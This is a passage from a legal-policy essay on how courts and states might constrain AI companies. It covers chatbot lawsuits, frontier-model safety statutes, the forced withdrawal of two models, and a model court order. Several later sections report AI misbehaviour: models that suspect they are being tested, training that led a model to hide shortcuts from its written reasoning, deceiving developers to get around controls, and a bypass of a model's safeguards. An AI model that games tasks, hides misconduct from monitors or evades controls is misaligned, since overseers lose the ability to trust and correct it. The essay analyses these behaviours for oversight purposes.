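In 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue an AI chatbot company when it sued Character Technologies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June. The Florida Attorney General's Office is also conducting a criminal investigation, which began after prosecutors read conversations between ChatGPT and the gunman in a fatal 2025 university shooting. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reports that a coalition of state attorneys general was investigating OpenAI by mid-June and that the company said it was cooperating.

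Families have sued too. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google, which had licensed Character's technology, agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others without publishing the terms. Character Technologies had already stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. A private settlement may compensate a family, but nobody else can check whether the company keeps its promises unless a judge adopts the settlement as an order, as in the Meta housing case.

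In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI and asked for specific safeguards. The table sorts their requests and Florida's by how much each prescribes, and shows them beside the orders in the Meta cases.

| What the order would do | Meta cases | Requests in the OpenAI cases |
|---|---|---|
| Require disclosure | Safety information for teenagers (granted) | Warnings about psychological dependency (Raine) |
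| Require outside checks | Reviewer for housing advertisements (agreed); child safety monitor (refused) | Quarterly audits by an independent monitor (Raine) |
| Set a result | Limits on the audience gap (agreed); no sexualised chats with minors (granted) | No use of ChatGPT by minors (Florida) |
| Remove a feature | Special Ad Audience tool (agreed); night-time notifications (granted) | Features that prolong conversations (Florida) |
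| Specify the design | 90-hour limit (granted); changes to algorithms (refused) | No first-person language (Florida); automatic end to conversations about suicide methods (Raine) |

The 90-hour limit shows that an order can be specific without being technical. Anyone can understand it, and Meta already records how long people use its apps. An order to end conversations about suicide methods automatically would be harder to carry out, because the software would have to distinguish a teenager in danger from a student writing about *Romeo and Juliet*. It might also cut off someone who needs to be told where to find help. A judge could require OpenAI to test several ways of responding and report the results before she chose one.

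### The companies' objections

Meta argued that New Mexico was asking for the impossible. *What To Watch For As Meta Stares Down NM Injunction Trial* (Salvatore, 2026) quotes its complaint that the orders would force "a different Instagram to exist in New Mexico". Meta also warned that it could withdraw its services from the state, according to an Associated Press report carried by DRG News (2026). This threat is weaker than the one in *Black Sash*, where people would have gone hungry without their grants. But Judge Biedscheid found that Meta's platforms help small businesses and isolated people, and he took care not to make the platforms unworkable. Meta can hardly call the measures it proposed impractical, although it could fairly say that about some of the measures he refused to order.

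Companies also object that an order against one of them leaves its competitors unrestricted. The judge largely accepted this argument when considering remedies. He thought strict age checks on Instagram alone would push children onto other apps, and that rules for common features such as autoplay should come from legislators. But he did not accept it as a defence to liability, because a factory that pollutes is still responsible when its neighbours pollute too (paragraph 100). Attorneys general can sue several companies or negotiate similar terms with each, as long as the terms don't conflict. That would be slower than legislation and would leave out companies that nobody sues.

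The free speech objection is harder to answer for chatbots than for social media. Biedscheid could restrict notifications and hide "likes" without changing what anyone posted. A chatbot's product is its words, so most changes to its behaviour also change what it tells people. Florida can reply that a company has no right to deceive its customers, and that age limits and truthful warnings leave adults' conversations alone. That reply is weaker for Florida's attack on first-person language, because a chatbot can use the word "I" without deceiving anyone, and a court-ordered ban on the word would control the wording of every answer.

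## Decisions to release the most capable AI models

When a company releases a frontier model, it decides how much risk other people will bear, and no American statute makes it get a regulator's approval first. Anyone who wants courts to review these decisions with the tools of the housing and medicine cases has to defend five claims:

1. The developer or the government has a duty that a court can enforce.
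2. The court can examine the reasons for the decision.
3. A claimant can prove a breach before a disaster happens.
4. The court can order a plan without writing it.
5. Someone can check whether the defendant complies.

If there is no duty, the judge must dismiss the case. If nobody can check compliance, she can make an order but may never learn whether it worked.

### Promises that developers write for themselves

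Three American states have created duties for frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most of its rules to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using over 10²⁶ computing operations. According to AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each of these companies must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company tests for catastrophic risk, reviews its safeguards before a release and uses outside assessors.

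The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

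New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern. The table draws on the New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act and the law firm Wilson Sonsini's comparison of the three laws (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Publish and follow a framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
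| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

In all three states, a company's central duty is to keep promises it wrote itself. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, but a company could address all ten with weak tests and still comply. A company also has 30 days after materially changing its framework to publish the new version and a justification, so it could drop a test, release a model the next day and explain the change a few weeks later.

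New York came closer to a reasonableness test. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 also prohibited large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated an amendment and signed it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment removed this rule. It also cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. For a company just large enough to fall under these laws, with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine would be 0.2 percent of its revenue.

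A structural injunction requires more than the power to fine. The sections on violations in the California and New York laws mention only penalties, although *From Transparency to Oversight*, published by the legal news service JD Supra, says that New York's attorney general may also seek injunctions. That authority might come from a separate statute against repeated or persistent illegality in business. California's SB 53 preserves remedies under other laws, so the state's attorney general could seek an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law by arguing that a developer's failure to follow its framework is an unlawful business practice. The developer would reply that legislators deliberately provided only for a penalty.

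Private claimants have fewer legal options. New York and Illinois expressly deny them the right to sue under the new laws. California does not expressly deny that right, but a private person can sue under its Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property.

SB 53 provides for injunctions in only one situation, when an employee responsible for handling safety risks asks a court to stop the company from punishing her for reporting a danger or a violation. The injunction stays in force during an appeal. It would not change the model, but it protects the person most likely to know that the company skipped a test.

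### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Governments also make release decisions. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary federal reviews of new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models.

At 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter instructing it to prevent any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). It could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

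The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said that a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor software vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and other public models could find.

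A judge following the nevirapine case could have reviewed the order without testing the software herself. She could have requested the partner's report and asked whether officials had tried the same method on competing models and why the order covered a Canadian accountant as well as a hostile army. But an American judge had little authority to ask most of this, because section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts most export-control decisions from the judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute applied in the *State Farm* ruling on car safety.

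A claimant could still argue that the department had acted *ultra vires*, or outside its legal powers, but would have to show a plain violation of the statute, not just poor reasoning. The D.C. Circuit (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington, considered such a claim from Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company on an export blacklist. The company denied the department's finding that it used forced labour, but the court upheld the refusal to grant it an injunction.

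The June letter was more vulnerable to this argument than the blacklisting was. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied to all foreign nationals. Export rules treat the "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Someone who asks Fable a question receives an answer but never sees the model's source code or its weights, the numbers that training produces.

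The department could have answered that competitors can train their own models on Fable's answers, so access to Fable gives away the technology. The article replies that the rules do not treat sharing a program's machine-readable code as a release, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. A court could decide this dispute without considering how dangerous Fable was, so a government win would leave the evidence about the danger unexamined.

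Plaintiffs could also bring constitutional claims, for example that the government had denied them a fair procedure. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued in Washington on 23 June, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which its own product depended on. The models became available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). That was eight days after Legion sued, and the government could now argue that the court had nothing left to decide.

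### Reviewing the government's reasons

Another dispute between Anthropic and the government shows that a court can pause government measures when ordinary review is available. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In February and March 2026, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from dealing with it. Anthropic sued in March, and Judge Rita Lin paused the measures on 26 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026).

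Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August, in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She cited *State Farm* and compared the Pentagon's explanations with its own records. An official had sworn on 17 March that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. He dropped the claim in his next statement a week later, and it became undisputed that Anthropic did not have the access to do either. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might poison a future update.

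The timing was also suspicious, because the four-page memorandum justifying the measures came after two of the three had taken effect. The official who wrote it emailed Anthropic the day after the designation became final to say that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. Lin concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext and that the government was punishing the company for its criticism.

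She did not need to decide whether Claude was safe enough to use in weapons, and she left the Pentagon free to buy AI from someone else. The case was relatively easy because the records contradicted the explanation. Officials who relied on a careful technical report would be much harder to challenge. A narrower case about a different designation rule was still pending in the Washington appeals court, according to Fortune (2026).

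The government therefore faced closer review when it blacklisted a supplier than when it removed a product worldwide. An informal request can avoid review entirely. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to selected partners because the government asked it to, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Because OpenAI agreed, there was no order for a court to set aside. Officials approved a broad launch in July. In August the administration reportedly finished its framework for reviewing model releases but kept it secret. A secret framework would not have met the publicity requirement in the nevirapine case.

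### Proving a breach before anyone is hurt

A developer's reasons are easier to obtain than the government's were in June, at least once a lawsuit has begun. SB 53 lets a company redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but the company must keep the full versions for five years. A judge can order the company to produce them, and can read them in private or restrict access to lawyers and experts. Before a lawsuit, though, an outsider who has seen only the redacted version may not know there are grounds to sue.

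METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. With access to the company's internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, but the redactions mean that readers must take the estimate largely on trust. In a separate review, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

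Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company either observes or expects the speed-up. In a securities filing on 10 November, the company said that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. If an attorney general claimed that Anthropic should have recognised this in August, a judge would have to decide what a reasonable company would have predicted from data that few people outside Anthropic have seen. The judge would probably defer to the company unless its own staff had warned it.

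A skipped test is far easier to prove than a release that was too dangerous. The company promised the test in its framework, and it either has a test report dated before the release or does not. Under all three state laws, a company that breaks its framework can owe a penalty even if nobody is injured, so an attorney general can act before a disaster if the breach is procedural. Proving that a company ran every test but still released a model that was too dangerous would require a prediction about the model and a legal standard for acceptable risk, which none of the three laws sets.

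The duty to report incidents is less useful as an early warning. California's legislators narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. One important exception is that developers must still report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

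### Checking a model that may suspect a test

Courts could draw inspectors from the outside evaluators who already work with developers. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's, according to its *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

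These assessors see much more than an ordinary auditor would. But the companies chose them and agreed on the limits of their work, so a court that relied on them would face the same limits. A court order could give an assessor the right to see the documents it needs and require it to send the judge an unredacted report, with a shorter version for the public.

Even inspectors with access to an AI model face a problem that New York's housing inspectors did not have with mould. The model may behave differently when it suspects that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. This does not prove that the model behaved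 better because of its suspicion, but it makes good results from such a test weaker evidence of how the model will behave in ordinary use.

A training accident at Google suggests how a court order could make matters worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a penalty meant to discourage a model from taking shortcuts in its tasks. The company mistakenly applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

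If a judge had ordered Google to halve the number of shortcuts that appeared in the model's reasoning, the accidental training run would have easily met that target while making the remaining misconduct harder to see. A landlord who closes a work order without fixing the leak does so knowingly, but an AI developer could hide misconduct unintentionally, because training changes whatever the penalty is applied to, even by accident.

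A judge who sets a measured target should therefore measure the model's behavior directly instead of relying on what the model reports. Meta's housing settlement did this by measuring who saw each advertisement. For a frontier model, the order could forbid the developer to train the model against the monitor that checks compliance, and let the assessor keep some tests secret. It could also require separate figures for shortcuts the model disclosed and those it did not. Google could report the second figure only because it had a way to detect undisclosed shortcuts, and no such method is likely to catch them all.

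### How these cases differ from housing and medicine

Supervised orders work through a cycle of planning, reporting and correction, which is suitable only if people can survive the first mistake. A badly planned housing programme does serious harm, but the city can improve it the following year. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, a judge cannot repair the damage by ordering a better plan.

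A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers within hours, as Anthropic showed in June, although users keep whatever they have already learned from it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can copy and run the model, and no court order will recover every copy. A judge therefore has a much stronger reason to act before the weights are published than before a release on the developer's own computers, even on incomplete evidence.

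Courts also move more slowly than the industry. Lin reached her final ruling about six months after the Pentagon's first measures, which is fast for a lawsuit. By November Anthropic had introduced a successor to Mythos 5, one of the models withdrawn in June, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A useful order would therefore have to cover the company's practice for future releases, not just a single model.

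Publicity helped the claimants in the earlier cases. Anyone could visit the sports field in Wallacedene and count the toilets, but few people can inspect an unreleased AI model. Fully describing the model's dangerous abilities might also help criminals. Outside researchers and journalists can therefore do less to correct a judge who has misunderstood the evidence, so judges will need their own experts more often than they did in the housing cases.

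Most claimants also want the court to stop something, whereas the nevirapine claimants wanted the government to provide something. Halting a release would deprive people who are not in court of a useful product because of a danger that may never occur. Legion was an exception because it sued to have a model restored. Its position was like that of the nevirapine claimants, except that no specialist regulator had found Fable 5 safe.

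### An order after a skipped test

Suppose a developer's framework promises that an outside laboratory will test every new model before release to see whether it could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. A competitor launches first, so the developer releases its model on 1 March without the test. An employee tells California's attorney general, who sues for a penalty and an injunction. The model runs only on the developer's own computers, and the judge accepts that the Unfair Competition Law allows her to issue an order.

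A judge could model her order on the one in the South African nevirapine case, but she would also need reports and an independent check, because the AI company profits from releasing the model and holds nearly all the evidence.

| Clause | What the order would require | Technical threshold the judge would have to choose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Finding | A declaration that the company broke its framework by releasing the model without the outside test | None |
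| 2. Temporary limit | The company blocks requests for dangerous biological help until the test is finished | Which requests are dangerous, and how many the block may miss |
| 3. Plan | Within 10 days, a named officer files a sworn plan for the test, with dates and the action that will follow each possible result | How much help to an untrained person is too much |
| 4. Independent check | An assessor approved by the court tests the model with and without its safeguards and gives the judge an unredacted report | How thorough the test must be, and when to discount a result because the model suspected a test |
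| 5. Reporting dates | The company reports after 30 and 60 days, then every three months for a year, and 14 days before it releases a substantially modified model | What counts as a substantial modification |
| 6. Leave to vary | The company may switch to an equally good or better test after seven days' notice to the assessor and the attorney general, but may not drop testing while the order lasts | What makes another test equally good |

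The judge can avoid making some of these choices herself. SB 53 requires each framework to explain how the company decides when it has substantially modified a model, so she can use the company's definition in clause 5. The assessor can propose how many attempts a thorough test needs, and both sides can comment. She could avoid defining dangerous requests by suspending the whole model, but then every user would lose access because of a risk in one subject.

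Clause 6 gives the company less freedom than the South African government had. An AI company may have commercial reasons to call a cheaper test "equally good", so the assessor should have a chance to object. Seven days is short enough that the order does not keep the company from adopting better tests as the science improves.

The threshold in clause 3 is the hardest issue for the judge to avoid. If testing shows that the model raises an untrained person's chance of success from 1 percent to 3 percent, somebody has to decide whether that increase is acceptable. A framework might define the limit, or it might refer only to "significant" help. None of the three state laws authorizes an official to set the figure. The judge could accept the company's interpretation if the company supports it with reasons and evidence, but if she rejects it, she will have to adopt somebody else's.

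The order may also lead the company's lawyers to advise it to promise less next time, because it punishes the company for breaking a specific promise. A framework that commits to "appropriate testing" is difficult to violate. Illinois's auditors may reduce this incentive by publishing their recommended improvements, but they will mainly assess whether a developer followed its framework, and their work does not begin until 2028.

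### Liability, regulators and licences

Liability lets the developer choose its own precautions, so no one has to set technical thresholds before a release. This uses the developer's knowledge and works fairly well for common, moderate harms, but it works badly for catastrophes because no company can pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer with $20 billion faces a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $200 million, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. If a criminal misused the model, the developer could also blame the criminal, an argument that the RAISE Act expressly preserves.

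A regulator could set thresholds before a dispute arises and revise them without waiting for a lawsuit. Judges could then rely on something like the medicines council's approval of nevirapine. The existing state offices are far from being such a regulator. New York's office can make rules to carry out the Act and can require more reporting and publication, but the Act does not make it responsible for deciding whether a model is safe. Proposed federal legislation would have the government license independent organisations to audit large developers, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The developers would still hire the auditors, who might worry about losing a client.

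Licensing would go further by requiring approval before release. It suits harms that cannot be undone, because the model stays off the market while officials examine it. Just Security similarly objects that the voluntary federal reviews cannot bind a developer that declines to take part. Shortly before the June letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, as Rozenshtein notes. But he also wanted protection against political favouritism. An official who controls releases can use that power to reward a friendly company, and unnecessary delays keep useful tools from the people who need them.

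Courts could limit this danger if the licensing law gave them standards and procedures to enforce. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends that officials publish criteria for restricting a model that is already in use, including how severe a flaw must be. A proposal in War on the Rocks would put the burden of proof on the government, require an independently validated finding and a written decision, and let restrictions lapse if officials miss their deadlines. A judge could check whether officials had met most of these requirements without deciding for herself whether a model is safe.

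Congress might want to exempt the licensing agency from ordinary administrative procedure so that it could keep pace with new models. Export controls already have such an exemption. It let the Commerce Department act within hours in June, but it also kept courts from requiring the department to justify its decision under the test that Lin applied to the Pentagon.
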